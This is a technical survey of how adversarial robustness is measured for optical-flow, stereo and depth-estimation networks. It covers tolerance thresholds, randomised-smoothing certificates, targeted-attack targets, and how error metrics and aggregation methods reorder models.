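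The effect of random noise is a very low threshold when used on its own. If a model has one output that depends linearly on d input values, random noise of a given L2 size typically moves the output about 1/√d as far as the worst perturbation of that size. A KITTI frame pair has 2.8 million colour values, so √d is about 1,700. An attack that achieved only 1% of the largest possible change would still move the output about 17 times as far as noise. Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows that even a weak attack may easily beat noise.

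Nguyen and Raff derived a tolerance from the training data. They argue that a regression output should change somewhat when its input does, and that a model should ideally be allowed to change as much as the true function does. Since the true function is unknown, they estimate its change as the difference between a training example's label and its nearest neighbour's. Their defence penalises only output changes larger than this. The same difference could be used in an evaluation to set a separate θ for each input. But these thresholds would be erratic, because two neighbours that happen to share a label would produce a tolerance of zero. For photographs, the nearest neighbour also usually lies far outside any attack budget, so its label is weak evidence of how much the output should change within the budget.

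The best justification for a threshold is a requirement of the system that uses the output. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, start from a limit on the final position error, such as 1 metre. Their network locates keypoints in the image, and a separate geometric calculation turns these into a position and orientation. They analyse how sensitive that calculation is to keypoint errors and work backwards to the error allowed for each keypoint. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) builds on this for estimating the pose of a parked aeroplane, and describes the allowed keypoint deviations with a set of linear inequalities. Its score, the verified rate, leaves out images on which the keypoint errors were already unacceptable before any alteration, so a model can have a high verified rate even if it fails on many unaltered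 images.

Working backwards like this can show that no single threshold in the model's own unit is suitable for every case. Take a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and 0.5 metres between its lenses. Overestimating an object's distance by 1 metre means a disparity error of 3.2 pixels if the object is 10 metres away, but only 0.14 pixels if it is 50 metres away. A 3-pixel threshold would be about right for the near object, but an attack on the far one wouldn't count as a success even if it raised the estimated distance to 87 metres.

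An application's tolerance is still partly a matter of judgement. Somebody has to choose the 1 metre, and translating it into keypoint errors relies on a linear approximation. In the fog study, the researchers said they used 0.5 radians because a threshold of 1 radian took longer to train and gave similar images. They did not derive the threshold from how far a car can safely turn off course.

### Certified robustness for regression

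In 2018, Nguyen and Raff could not see how to extend provable defences from classifiers to regression. Those defences guarantee that a small perturbation does not change the predicted class, but even a small perturbation nearly always changes a regression output slightly. Later researchers avoided this problem by allowing the output to change by up to θ and proving that no perturbation within some radius R changes it by more. This proof is called a certificate, and it makes R a lower bound on ε_min(θ). The size of any perturbation that succeeds as an attack is an upper bound.

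Most of this work uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the model f by an average over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)], where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

In practice the evaluator runs f on thousands of noisy copies. Adding a small δ to the input shifts the cloud of copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the two averages can differ a lot only if f takes extreme values where they don't. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, limit those extremes through C, the variance of f's outputs over the noisy copies. For a model with a single output they prove that g moves by no more than θ if the L2 size of the perturbation is at most

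R = σ · √(log(1 + θ²/C)).

If θ equals the standard deviation of the outputs, √C, the radius is 0.83σ. Doubling θ raises the radius to 1.27σ, and as θ approaches zero, so does the radius. Solving the formula for θ at a given budget also gives an upper bound on the deviation.

Other certificates need θ before the first measurement. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, have the user define a range of acceptable outputs, and then estimate the probability p that the model's output on a noisy copy falls inside it. For a single noisy run, they prove that the output stays acceptable with probability at least P under any perturbation of L2 size up to

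R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and P = 80%, a p of 95% gives a radius of 0.080 and a p of 90% gives 0.044. At 70% the formula turns negative and there is no certificate. Narrowing the acceptable range lowers p, so a demanding user gets a smaller radius from the same model.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) shows that at P = 50% this radius equals that of a classifier with two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. Regression has no class boundary of its own, so the tolerance serves as one. The paper's own method, α-smoothing, discards a share α of the outputs at each end of the range before averaging the rest, because one extreme value can pull a plain average out of the acceptable range. If each of 50 noisy outputs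 is acceptable with probability 90%, discarding 20% at each end raises the guaranteed probability that the average is acceptable to 99%.

They tested it on a network that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. They give 0.5 metres in a scene 100 metres across as an example of a reasonable tolerance, but in the experiments they allowed 5 metres in two scenes and 1 metre in the third. The earlier *RS-Reg* results for one of these scenes used a "discount" of 200%, which triples the accepted distance from the prediction. Readers need to know such settings to interpret a certified radius.

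Zhang and Frank compared their strongest certificate, which also uses the slope of g and the known range of outputs, with α-smoothing on 100 images per task.

| Task | Tolerance θ | Mean radius, Zhang and Frank | Mean radius, α-smoothing | Images α-smoothing could not certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a handwritten digit | 10° | 0.210 | 0.120 | 6 |
| Age from a photograph of a face | 6 years | 2.152 | 0.817 | 59 |

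The face images had 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, so a perturbation of size 2.152 spread evenly over all the colour values changes each by about 5 steps out of 255, which is not far below common attack budgets. The improvement over α-smoothing depends on the tolerance θ. On a simple quadratic test function, Zhang and Frank's mean radius was 56% larger than α-smoothing's at θ = 0.2 (0.114 against 0.073) but only 8% larger at θ = 0.5 (0.250 against 0.231).

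Zhang and Frank's certificate takes the smoothed model's own clean prediction as its reference, so it guarantees stability but not accuracy. A model that gives every face the same age has C = 0 and an infinite radius. They therefore also count the digits whose predicted rotation is both certified and within 10° of the truth. At a radius of 0.15, 95% of digits met both conditions, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. At 0.25, the figures were 5% and 0%. Even for these digits, the certificate allows an error of up to 20° under attack, because a prediction can start 10° off and move another 10°.

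Zhang and Frank also attacked the digit model with PGD to see how conservative the certificates were. For 82 of the 100 digits, the attack found a perturbation that moved the output by more than 10°. These perturbations had an average size of 0.504, while the average certified radius was 0.146. The smallest harmful perturbation is somewhere between these two sizes, which differ by more than a factor of three. For the other 18 digits, the attack found no such perturbation up to a size of 5. In two cases it succeeded inside the certified radius, which should be impossible. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimating the variance and slope from a finite number of noisy copies. Their guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and that level is itself approximate.

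Certificates of this kind are still far from covering a flow or disparity map. Zhang and Frank's certificate applies to a single output number. *RS-Reg* allows many outputs, but its radius is the smallest over all of them, so the least stable pixel would set the radius for the whole map. When the attack budget is an L∞ bound, larger images also weaken the guarantee. *RS-Reg* converts an L2 radius to an L∞ radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of input values, and this divisor is about 1,100 for the colour photographs in its camera experiments. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 0.1 then protects against changes to each value of about 0.02 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, while attacks are commonly allowed 8.

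## Targeted attacks: how the choice of target sets the score

For a targeted attack, the reference output is the target output t. The distance to target is

T = M(f(x+δ), t),

and a smaller T means a more successful attack. Schmalfuss and colleagues use it, with EPE as the distance M, to measure the strength of attacks on optical flow. They consider two attacks fully comparable if both have the same target, the same norm and the same bound on the perturbation. The network and the images have to be the same too.

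Two results for RAFT don't show which attack is stronger, even though both measure how close the predicted flow came to a target of zero. With their attack CosPGD, Agnihotri and colleagues got to within 1.55 pixels of zero on Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film. Schmalfuss and colleagues got to within 3.54 pixels on KITTI. CosPGD could change each colour value by 8/255, about 3% of the range, while the attack on KITTI was limited to an average change of 0.5%. The two datasets also contain different amounts of motion to remove.

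### What each target would mean in the world

| Target | Definition | Meaning | Depends on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero flow | t = 0 | Nothing moves relative to the camera | No |
| Reversed flow | t = −f(x) | Everything moves the opposite way at the same speed | Yes |
| Flow from another scene | a fixed flow field | The motion of a different scene | No |
| Zero disparity | t = 0 | Every point is infinitely far away | No |
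| Rescaled depth | t = (1 + α) · f(x) | The whole scene is closer or farther | Yes |
| Removed object | f(x) with the object's area filled in | The object is not there | Yes |

The meaning of zero flow depends on whether the camera is moving. For a fixed camera, it means that no moving object will be detected, so *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the goals of its attack. From a moving car, the road and buildings should appear to move past, so zero flow would mean that the car has stopped or that everything is moving with it. Reversed flow would make the scene ahead contract instead of expand, as if the car were driving backwards.

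Schmalfuss and colleagues recommend zero flow as the target for universal perturbations because it is the same for every image. A reversed-flow target depends on the network's clean prediction. If two networks predict different flow for the same frames, their targets also differ, so the condition of identical targets is not met.

Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so a target of zero disparity would push the whole scene out to infinity, unlike a target of zero flow, which represents no movement across the image. *A Global Adversarial Attack on Scene Flow* (Hasenbalg, 2023) attacks a network that estimates motion in three dimensions, and instead uses a target of zero change in disparity over time. Zero change means that a point stays at the same distance from the camera, so combining this target with zero flow describes a scene without motion. Hasenbalg notes that earlier attacks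 on stereo networks had no target. He also warns that a single distance to the combined target adds up different quantities, since one pixel of disparity change is not equivalent to one pixel of movement across the image.

*Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (Wong, Cicek and Soatto, 2020) attacks networks that predict depth from a single image, mostly using Monodepth2 (2019) and 200 KITTI images. The targets are depth maps in which the scene is rescaled, mirrored or replaced with another scene, or in which a single object is removed or moved. To remove a pedestrian, the paper sets the target depth inside the pedestrian's outline by interpolating between the depths along its edge. The score is the absolute difference between the attacked prediction and the target, divided by the target depth.

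### The starting distance

Before any attack, the clean prediction is already some distance from the target:

T₀ = M(f(x), t)

T₀ is the average length of the clean flow vectors when the target is zero flow, and exactly twice that when the target is reversed flow, because v and −v are 2‖v‖ apart. An attack towards reversed flow must therefore change the flow twice as much to reach its target.

Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked RAFT on KITTI with two targets, zero flow and reversed flow, under the same 0.5% budget. The starting distance to zero flow, 32.37 pixels, comes from a run that failed to change the flow. The table shows their best attack for each target. The starting distance for reversed flow, the distance closed and the share closed are our calculations from their figures.

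| RAFT on KITTI | Zero flow | Reversed flow |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target before the attack, T₀ | 32.37 px | 64.74 px |
| Distance to target after the attack, T | 3.54 px | 18.84 px |
| Distance closed, T₀ − T | 28.83 px | 45.90 px |
| Share of the distance closed, 1 − T/T₀ | 89% | 71% |
| Deviation from the clean prediction | 29.31 px | 47.99 px |

The zero-flow attack looks more than five times as successful as the reversed-flow attack when measured by distance to target. Its share closed is also higher, but only by 89% to 71%. The reversed-flow attack has the larger deviation, moving the output by 48 pixels instead of 29. Both columns use the same network, images and budget, so these differences come from the choice of target.

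The depth results of Wong and colleagues need the same correction. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 of 255 steps. Within that limit, they could move the whole predicted scene 5% or 10% closer or farther with a remaining error of less than about 0.5%. Turning the predicted scene upside down, which they call the most challenging task, left an error of about 15%.

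But the clean prediction is already close to a rescaled target. If the target is 10% farther away, the prediction is only 9% off before the attack. It is much farther off when the target is an upside-down scene. Suppose a point on the road is 8 metres away and its mirrored counterpart at the top of the image is 40 metres away. The flipped target swaps their depths, so the relative errors start at 80% and 400%, an average of 240%. An attack that reduced this average to 15% would remove 94% of the initial error, about the same share as in the rescaling attack.

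Wong and colleagues have other evidence that the upside-down target is hard to reach. In failed attempts, parts of cars stayed at the bottom of the depth map. When they gave the network an upside-down photograph, it still placed the nearest surfaces at the bottom, where the sky now was. VNL, a network trained on indoor scenes, did not have this bias and was easier to push into a vertical flip than a horizontal one. So how hard a target is to reach depends partly on the outputs the network was trained on, and the share closed does not correct for that.

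The share closed is also unreliable when the starting distance is small. If the camera car is waiting at a red light and nothing else is moving, the clean flow is already close to zero. An attack towards zero flow then succeeds without changing anything, and dividing by T₀ turns tiny differences into large percentages. Dividing the average T by the average T₀, as in the table above, is safer than averaging per-image shares, but it gives more weight to images with fast motion.

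An average over pixels can also hide an uneven result. Agnihotri and colleagues plot the distribution of per-pixel distances from the target, zero flow, for RAFT on KITTI. After 40 rounds of ordinary PGD, many pixels were near the target but others kept much of their original motion, and in one example a moving car was still recognisable. CosPGD gives less weight to pixels it measures as already close to the target. It left fewer pixels far from zero, and in the same example the car blended into the background. If the attacker's goal is for a car to go unnoticed, that difference matters more than the average.

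### Missing the target but moving the output

Some losses cannot pursue some targets. Earlier attacks on optical flow used the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors a and t:

cos(a, t) = (a · t) / (‖a‖ · ‖t‖)

A zero vector has no direction, so the fraction in this loss becomes 0/0 when t = 0. If the software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid this, the result is 0 for every a. In either case the attack has no usable gradient. When Schmalfuss and colleagues tried this loss on RAFT with a zero target, the distance to target stayed at 32.37 pixels and the deviation was 0.00. A reader who saw only the deviation could conclude that RAFT was perfectly robust.

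CosPGD also uses cosine similarity, but it can be used with a zero target because it first applies a softmax, which turns the two components of each flow vector into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax turns a zero vector into (0.5, 0.5), which has a direction, but it does the same to every other vector with two equal components. The published formula therefore treats a pixel moving 10 pixels right and 10 down as perfectly aligned with zero flow and gives it no weight in the attack, although it is 14 pixels from the target. This may matter little on KITTI if few pixels move in exactly that direction.

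With reversed flow as the target, the cosine loss does have a gradient, but it ignores length. Suppose the clean flow at a pixel is 10 pixels to the right, so that the target is 10 pixels to the left. An attacked flow of 50 pixels to the left gets a perfect cosine score although it is 40 pixels from the target. Something like this may explain the results for RAFT:

| Loss used to pursue reversed flow | Distance to target | Deviation |
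|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.74 px | 0 px |
| EPE, best version | 18.84 px | 47.99 px |
| Cosine, colours kept valid by a change of variables | 86.00 px | 40.19 px |
| Cosine, colours kept valid by clipping | 129.44 px | 81.35 px |

Both cosine attacks ended farther from the target than they started. The one with clipping doubled the distance, yet it produced by far the largest deviation. Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute this to an optimisation that did not converge. Ranked by deviation, this failed targeted attack is the most damaging in the table.

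They saw a milder form of this disagreement with I-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps. At average changes of 1% or more, I-FGSM moved the flow about as far from the clean prediction as their own attack did, but didn't bring the flow as close to zero.

For a model with continuous outputs, moving away from the clean prediction is a different goal from approaching a target. For a classifier, the two mostly coincide, because lowering the probability of the original class raises the probabilities of the others. Wong and colleagues tested DAG, an attack built on that principle, on depth networks. DAG pushes the output away from the original prediction while pulling it towards the target. It overshot the target depth and had larger errors than an attack that only minimised the distance to the target.

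### Whether any target can be reached

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* concludes that an attacker who knows the network and the input frames can produce virtually any flow. One target was a flow field in the shape of the number 42, unrelated to the street scene in the frames. Others were flow fields from different KITTI scenes. The measurements cover 10 randomly chosen KITTI image pairs and three networks (RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC), with L∞ budgets of 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, or about 0.5 to 5 brightness steps out of 255. The attacked flow ended up closer to the target than to the true flow, and larger budgets moved it closer to the target.

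This is good evidence that networks can output flow unrelated to the scene, but not that they can output any flow. To end up closer to the target than to the truth, an attack only has to cover slightly more than half the distance between them. An attack that covered 55% would pass, while the zero-flow attack on RAFT covered 89%. That distance may also be short to begin with, because most KITTI scenes show a street from a car driving forward and so have similar flow fields.

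On five networks, Schmalfuss and colleagues came close to all three of their targets, including a flow field from Sintel, when they allowed an average change of 10% of the colour range, 20 times the budget in their main comparison. In their zero-flow attack on RAFT, 5% was enough to erase the predicted motion. They note that it is unclear in advance whether a network can output a given target, which is one reason they fix the budget and measure how close the attack gets.

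Universal perturbations do far worse than perturbations computed for each image pair. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, a universal perturbation with a budget of 0.02 left most flow predictions largely intact, and the error rose strongly only at larger budgets. The paper infers that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream. For RAFT on KITTI, Schmalfuss and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for each image pair reduced the distance to zero flow by 88%, while the best universal one reduced it by only 12%, from 32.37 to 28.53 pixels. On Sintel, however, a universal perturbation still moved RAFT's flow by 8.44 pixels on average, so it is too strong to call flow networks robust to universal attacks in general.

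Success against a zero-flow target is harder to interpret when the attack adds the same universal pattern to both frames. The pattern itself doesn't move, so a network that predicts less motion might be correct about the altered frames. Schmalfuss and colleagues considered this explanation because identical patterns moved predictions slightly closer to zero flow than patterns optimised separately for each frame. But identical patterns also moved predictions closer to reversed flow (60.15 pixels away against 61.04 for RAFT), which a motionless texture wouldn't explain. They suspect that a pattern generalises better when it has to work in both frames.

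### Changing one object and leaving the rest alone

An attacker may want to change the output for one car and nothing else. The average deviation over the whole image is a poor score for such an attack. If the car covers 5% of the frame and its predicted flow changes by 20 pixels, the average deviation is 1 pixel, the same as if the flow had changed by 1 pixel everywhere.

Distance to target has a similar problem. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1% of the image and stands 10 metres away, in front of a background at 40 metres. If the attack aims to remove the pedestrian, the target matches the clean prediction on the other 99% of pixels. The average relative error is then 0.75% before the attack begins, about as low as it is after an attack successfully rescales a whole scene.

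Koren, Talker and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow*, use one score on the object and another for everything else:

- D_on = average deviation over the object's pixels
- D_off = average deviation over all other pixels

Their attack maximises D_on − α · D_off, where a larger α puts more weight on leaving the rest unchanged. They measure both terms with the sum of absolute differences in the attack and with EPE in the results. They call the vehicle the "target" but do not prescribe a flow for it, so in this report's terms both scores are deviations and there is no distance to target.

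The attacks targeted vehicles in KITTI scenes on five networks and changed only the first frame, by about one brightness step on average. When the attack could alter the whole frame, adding the second term cut the unwanted change elsewhere by 60% and raised the change on the vehicles by 60%. When it could alter only the vehicles' pixels, adding the term cut the change elsewhere by 35% and left the change on the vehicles about the same.

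The increase on the vehicles is surprising, because an extra requirement cannot raise the largest deviation possible within a budget. The attack without the extra term must have stopped well short of that maximum, probably because it took only about two gradient steps. The extra term therefore helped a short search, and the 60% increase might shrink or disappear with a longer one.

Keeping D_off low also helps an attacker avoid detection. Koren and colleagues passed the attacked flow to a system that estimates the time to collision, and also ran attack detectors. One detector shifts the second frame back along the predicted flow and checks whether it matches the first, and others check how much the flow changes when the frame is slightly smoothed. At the same detection score, the attack with the extra term changed the time to collision up to three times as much as the attack without it. In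 their example, the attacked vehicle seemed closer to a collision than it was, which might cause needless braking. An attacker who wanted the car to fail to detect a real obstacle would need to specify the direction of the change, and D_on does not distinguish between the two directions.

Wong and colleagues set target outputs for single objects. They made pedestrians and cyclists disappear from the depth map, moved objects sideways by about 8% of the image, and moved vehicles upwards by about 42%, so that the vehicles seemed to fly. Altering one category of object was harder than rescaling the whole scene. When the target depth was 10% closer or farther, the remaining error was about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but about 6% for people and traffic signs. If those errors are averages over each category's own pixels, the attack achieved about 90% of the intended depth change for vehicles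 and about 40% for people.

They think changing one part is harder because the network uses the whole image to judge the depth of each part. When they restricted the perturbation to a person's own pixels, some people vanished completely, but others lost only their outer edges. When they altered only the surroundings, parts of the person still disappeared.

More recent attacks also target single objects. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) projects light onto a real object and makes parts of it vanish from the predicted depth. *BadDepth* (2025) plants a backdoor during training, so that a trigger in the image changes the depth of a chosen region. The depth elsewhere looks unaffected in its example images, and reporting D_on and D_off would quantify this.

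### When a targeted score says something about general robustness

A successful targeted attack always proves something about robustness. By the triangle inequality,

|T₀ − T| ≤ D ≤ T₀ + T,

where D is the deviation. If an attack starts 32 pixels from its target and ends 4 pixels from it, the output has moved by at least 28 pixels, so the largest deviation possible within the budget is at least that. A failed attack proves much less, because another target might have been easier to reach. Schmalfuss and colleagues repeat an argument from classification that targeted attacks can replace untargeted ones, since an attacker can try every target and keep the best result. That works for ten labels but not for the infinitely many flow fields a network could output.

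They consider the choice of target of minor importance for general robustness, so they score robustness by deviation. Their attack still needs a target, and they chose zero flow. As T approaches zero, both ends of the inequality approach T₀, so a fully successful attack on zero flow produces a deviation equal to the average length of the clean flow vectors. A larger budget can't increase it. For RAFT, that deviation is 32.37 pixels, while the failed cosine attack moved the output by 81.35 pixels with the same budget.

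The limit also differs between networks, which affects the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Schmalfuss and colleagues reported in 2022. The last column of this table is an estimate of each network's average clean flow length, the sum of the distance to zero and the deviation under universal perturbations. For RAFT the estimate is 32.1 pixels, close to the actual 32.37. The other estimates are rougher because the two figures come from perturbations optimised on different images.

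| Network | Distance to zero, perturbation per image pair | Distance to zero, universal | Deviation, universal | Estimated clean flow length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 4.54 px | 14.19 px | 2.25 px | 16.4 px |
| PWCNet | 4.28 px | 18.99 px | 2.99 px | 22.0 px |
| FlowNet2 | 3.22 px | 20.49 px | 3.29 px | 23.8 px |
| GMA | 3.59 px | 27.17 px | 3.81 px | 31.0 px |
| RAFT | 3.76 px | 28.53 px | 3.52 px | 32.1 px |

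Measured by distance to target, SpyNet is the hardest network to push to zero flow when each image pair has its own perturbation, but the easiest when all pairs share one universal perturbation. The ranking reverses because universal perturbations barely change the flow, which means their distance to target mostly reflects how much motion the network predicted before the attack.

With a separate perturbation for each image pair, all five networks' predicted flows end within 5 pixels of zero, so their deviations must be within 5 pixels of their clean flow lengths. The 2022 ranking by deviation is therefore largely a ranking by how much motion each network predicts. SpyNet predicts about half as much motion as RAFT on the same frames and is far less accurate on KITTI, so much of its apparent robustness may come from underestimating motion, which leaves less for an attack to remove.

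Dividing by the estimated flow length weakens the evidence for the trade-off but doesn't settle whether it exists. With a separate perturbation for each image pair, the attack closed about 72% of the distance to the target for SpyNet and 88% for RAFT, so SpyNet was still more robust. With universal perturbations, the deviation was about 14% of the clean flow length for SpyNet and 11% for RAFT, so RAFT was more robust.

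An evaluator measuring general robustness can avoid this limit by using an untargeted attack. Lao and colleagues, for example, directly maximise the EPE between the attacked prediction and the ground truth. Zero flow is still the right target when the concern is that a system will overlook a moving object.

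## Distance measures for flow, disparity and depth

An attacked flow field or depth map can differ from its reference output at hundreds of thousands of pixels, and an evaluator has to reduce those differences to one number. Some measures keep growing as the error at a few pixels increases, while others only count the pixels whose error exceeds a limit. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks or two models, even with the same images, attack budget and reference output.

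### What each measure counts

Mean EPE weights every pixel of error equally, so one flow vector that is off by 100 pixels counts as much as 100 vectors that are each off by 1. The root-mean-square error squares the errors before averaging them, so it is higher when the same total error falls on fewer vectors. The 1-pixel outlier rate is the share of vectors that are off by more than 1 pixel, no matter how much more.

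KITTI's outlier rates are called Fl for flow and D1 for disparity. Both use the limits of 3 pixels and 5% of the true value, and a pixel has to exceed both to count as an outlier:

error > max(3, 0.05 · |true value|).

The 3-pixel limit therefore applies to true values up to 60 pixels, and the 5% limit applies above that. An appendix by Oei and colleagues describes D1 with "or" instead of "and", which would count a 1-pixel error on a disparity of 10 pixels. However, the formula Wong and colleagues give for the official measure requires both conditions.

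Suppose an image has 100 pixels, each with a true motion of 20 pixels, and the clean prediction is perfect. One attack shifts every flow vector by 2 pixels, and another shifts two vectors by 100 pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | All vectors off by 2 px | Two vectors off by 100 px |
|---|---|---|
| Mean EPE | 2 px | 2 px |
| Root-mean-square error | 2 px | 14.1 px |
| 1-pixel outlier rate | 100% | 2% |
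| Fl | 0% | 2% |

The two attacks tie by mean EPE, and the two outlier rates disagree about which is stronger.

An outlier rate also stops distinguishing between attacks once nearly all pixels are outliers. In 2020, Wong and colleagues reached a D1 of 100% on the stereo networks PSMNet and DeepPruner with repeated gradient-sign steps. People and cars still had recognisable shapes in some of the attacked disparity maps, so a stronger attack could have done more damage without raising D1.

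*Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024) added a term to the usual loss to make the network's features for the left and right images less alike. Compared with the usual loss alone, this raised CREStereo's mean absolute error on KITTI by 219%, its root-mean-square error by 123% and its D1 by only 13%. Most of the increase in error probably came from pixels that were already outliers. The mean absolute error rose more than the root-mean-square error, which suggests that the new attack also spread the error more evenly.

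Flow researchers have also used the angular error. It adds a third component of 1 to both vectors and measures the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (u·u′ + v·v′ + 1) / (√(u² + v² + 1) · √(u′² + v′² + 1))

The extra 1 gives a zero vector a direction, which it lacks under plain cosine similarity, but it makes the angle very sensitive to errors where motion is slow. An attack that makes a stationary point appear to move by 1 pixel causes an angular error of 45°, while one that doubles a motion of 10 pixels causes an angular error of less than 3°, although the EPE is 10 pixels.

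For depth, most evaluators divide the error by the true depth. *SpatialBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that reconstruct 3D scenes, defines the absolute relative error as

AbsRel = (1/N) · Σᵢ |D̂ᵢ − Dᵢ| / Dᵢ,

where D̂ᵢ is the predicted depth at pixel i and Dᵢ the true depth. Doubling a correct depth gives an error of 100%, but halving it gives only 50%, and no attack that brings objects closer can exceed 100%. An attacker who wants a high AbsRel should therefore push the scene away. The root-mean-square error of the logarithms, which *SpatialBench* also reports, treats doubling and halving alike.

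The outlier-type measure for depth is δ₁, the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. Many models now score close to 100% on it, so *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 52 models, also reports the share within a factor of 1.03. An attack that changes every depth by 10% could sharply lower this stricter score while leaving δ₁ almost unchanged.

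### How the choice reorders flow models

RobustSpring's results for nine flow models show how much the choice of measure matters. Its 20 corruptions are not adversarial, but the scores are the same kind of deviations that an attack evaluation produces. The first three score columns are averages over the 20 corruptions, and the last column is our reading of the worst single corruption, which is rain for all nine models.

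| Model | Average EPE | Average 1-pixel rate | Average Fl | Median EPE | Schulze rank | Highest EPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 2.96 px | 17.52% | 9.05% | 1.20 px | 1 | 16.73 px |
| GMFlow | 2.98 px | 40.89% | 14.68% | 1.92 px | 5 | 8.60 px |
| MS-RAFT+ | 3.62 px | 23.39% | 12.21% | 1.71 px | 2 | 19.99 px |
| FlowFormer | 3.77 px | 21.53% | 11.21% | 2.14 px | 6 | 11.13 px |
| GMA | 4.03 px | 21.47% | 10.95% | 1.39 px | 3 | 33.00 px |
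| SpyNet | 4.29 px | 38.32% | 19.18% | 2.82 px | 7 | 18.20 px |
| RAFT | 5.64 px | 20.18% | 11.47% | 2.60 px | 9 | 42.41 px |
| FlowNet2 | 7.01 px | 18.84% | 11.09% | 1.47 px | 4 | 63.71 px |
| PWCNet | 7.25 px | 31.71% | 16.44% | 2.77 px | 8 | 40.18 px |

GMFlow is second best by average EPE but worst by the 1-pixel rate. FlowNet2 is second worst by average EPE but second best by the 1-pixel rate.

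Rain moved fewer of FlowNet2's flow vectors than GMFlow's, but it moved them much further. In FlowNet2, 48% of the vectors moved by more than 1 pixel, and those must have moved by about 131 pixels on average to produce the overall mean of 63.71. In GMFlow, 64% moved by more than 1 pixel, but only by about 13 pixels on average. GMFlow also makes many small errors on corruptions that barely affect FlowNet2. For example, pixelation moved 68% of GMFlow's vectors by more than 1 pixel, compared with 8% of FlowNet2's.

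The best stereo model in RobustSpring depends on the measure. By the median over corruptions, LEAStereo has the lowest 1-pixel rate (36.81%), GANet the lowest mean absolute deviation (6.40 pixels) and RAFT-Stereo the lowest D1 (6.23%). The tested versions of all three models were trained on the same synthetic dataset.

### Averages, medians and votes over test conditions

After averaging over pixels, an evaluator has one score per corruption or attack and must combine those too. Oei and colleagues report three summaries.

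The average depends heavily on the worst conditions. Rain alone contributes 3.19 of the 7.01 pixels in FlowNet2's average. Without rain and snow, FlowNet2's average would be 2.04 pixels, second only to SEA-RAFT's 1.89.

The median over 20 corruptions is the midpoint between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so it does not depend on how bad the worst nine are. FlowNet2 would keep its median of 1.47 pixels even if its score in rain were a hundred times higher. In both of Oei and colleagues' tables, the median is 1.20 pixels for SEA-RAFT and 1.39 for GMA, and recalculating the medians from the 20 individual scores gives the same values. In their discussion, however, they write that GMA has the lowest median.

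The Schulze method comes from voting theory, and treats each corruption as a voter that ranks the models.

1. For each pair of models, count the corruptions under which the first has the lower EPE. MS-RAFT+ beats GMA under 11 of the 20, for instance, and GMA beats RAFT under all 20.
2. Look for chains of such comparisons that lead from one model to another, and give each chain the strength of its weakest link.
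3. Rank model A above model B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

The chains settle cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a win by 0.01 pixels counts as much as a win by 50, which is why FlowNet2 comes fourth. It beats GMFlow under 10 corruptions, loses under 9 and ties under one, although its average is more than twice as high. The method also produces only an order, without scores, and adding a model means recalculating the order for all of them.

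An attacker who can choose the method will use whichever attack works best on the model, so the relevant summary is the model's highest score across attacks. By this measure, GMFlow is the most robust of the nine models, although it ranks fifth by the median and by Schulze voting. An average makes sense for ordinary corruptions if its weights reflect how often each condition occurs.

An average can also depend on which pixels it includes. RobustSpring has users upload only 0.05% of their pixels, and the scores match those on the full data almost exactly. Spring's original sample is 20 times larger but less accurate. It raises RAFT's average from 5.64 to 6.15 pixels because it includes a few frames at full resolution, which outweigh the others.

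Averaging over images can hide failures too. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) count an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels have a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth (δ₁ below 0.5). The depth model MoGe-3 has nearly the same average δ₁ on KITTI (0.926) and ETH3D (0.927), but it fails on 0.3% of KITTI images and 5.5% of ETH3D images. Jiang and colleagues did not attack any models, but an attack could produce the same pattern by ruining the predictions for a few images and leaving the others intact.

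### The same disparity error at different distances

Depth is Z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. If f·B is 400, a drop in disparity from 40 to 39 pixels moves a point from 10 to 10.3 metres, while a drop from 4 to 3 pixels moves it from 100 to 133 metres. For small errors, the depth error is roughly Z²/(f·B) times the disparity error, so the same disparity error causes a depth error about 100 times as large at ten times the distance.

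Switching from disparity to depth can therefore reverse the ranking of an attack on a near object and an attack on a far one.

| | Near object | Far object |
|---|---|---|
| Change in disparity | 40 → 30 px | 4 → 3 px |
| Change in depth | 10 → 13.3 m | 100 → 133.3 m |
| Disparity error | 10 px | 1 px |
| Depth error | 3.3 m | 33.3 m |
| Relative depth error | 33% | 33% |

D1 counts only the near object as wrong, while AbsRel treats the two alike.

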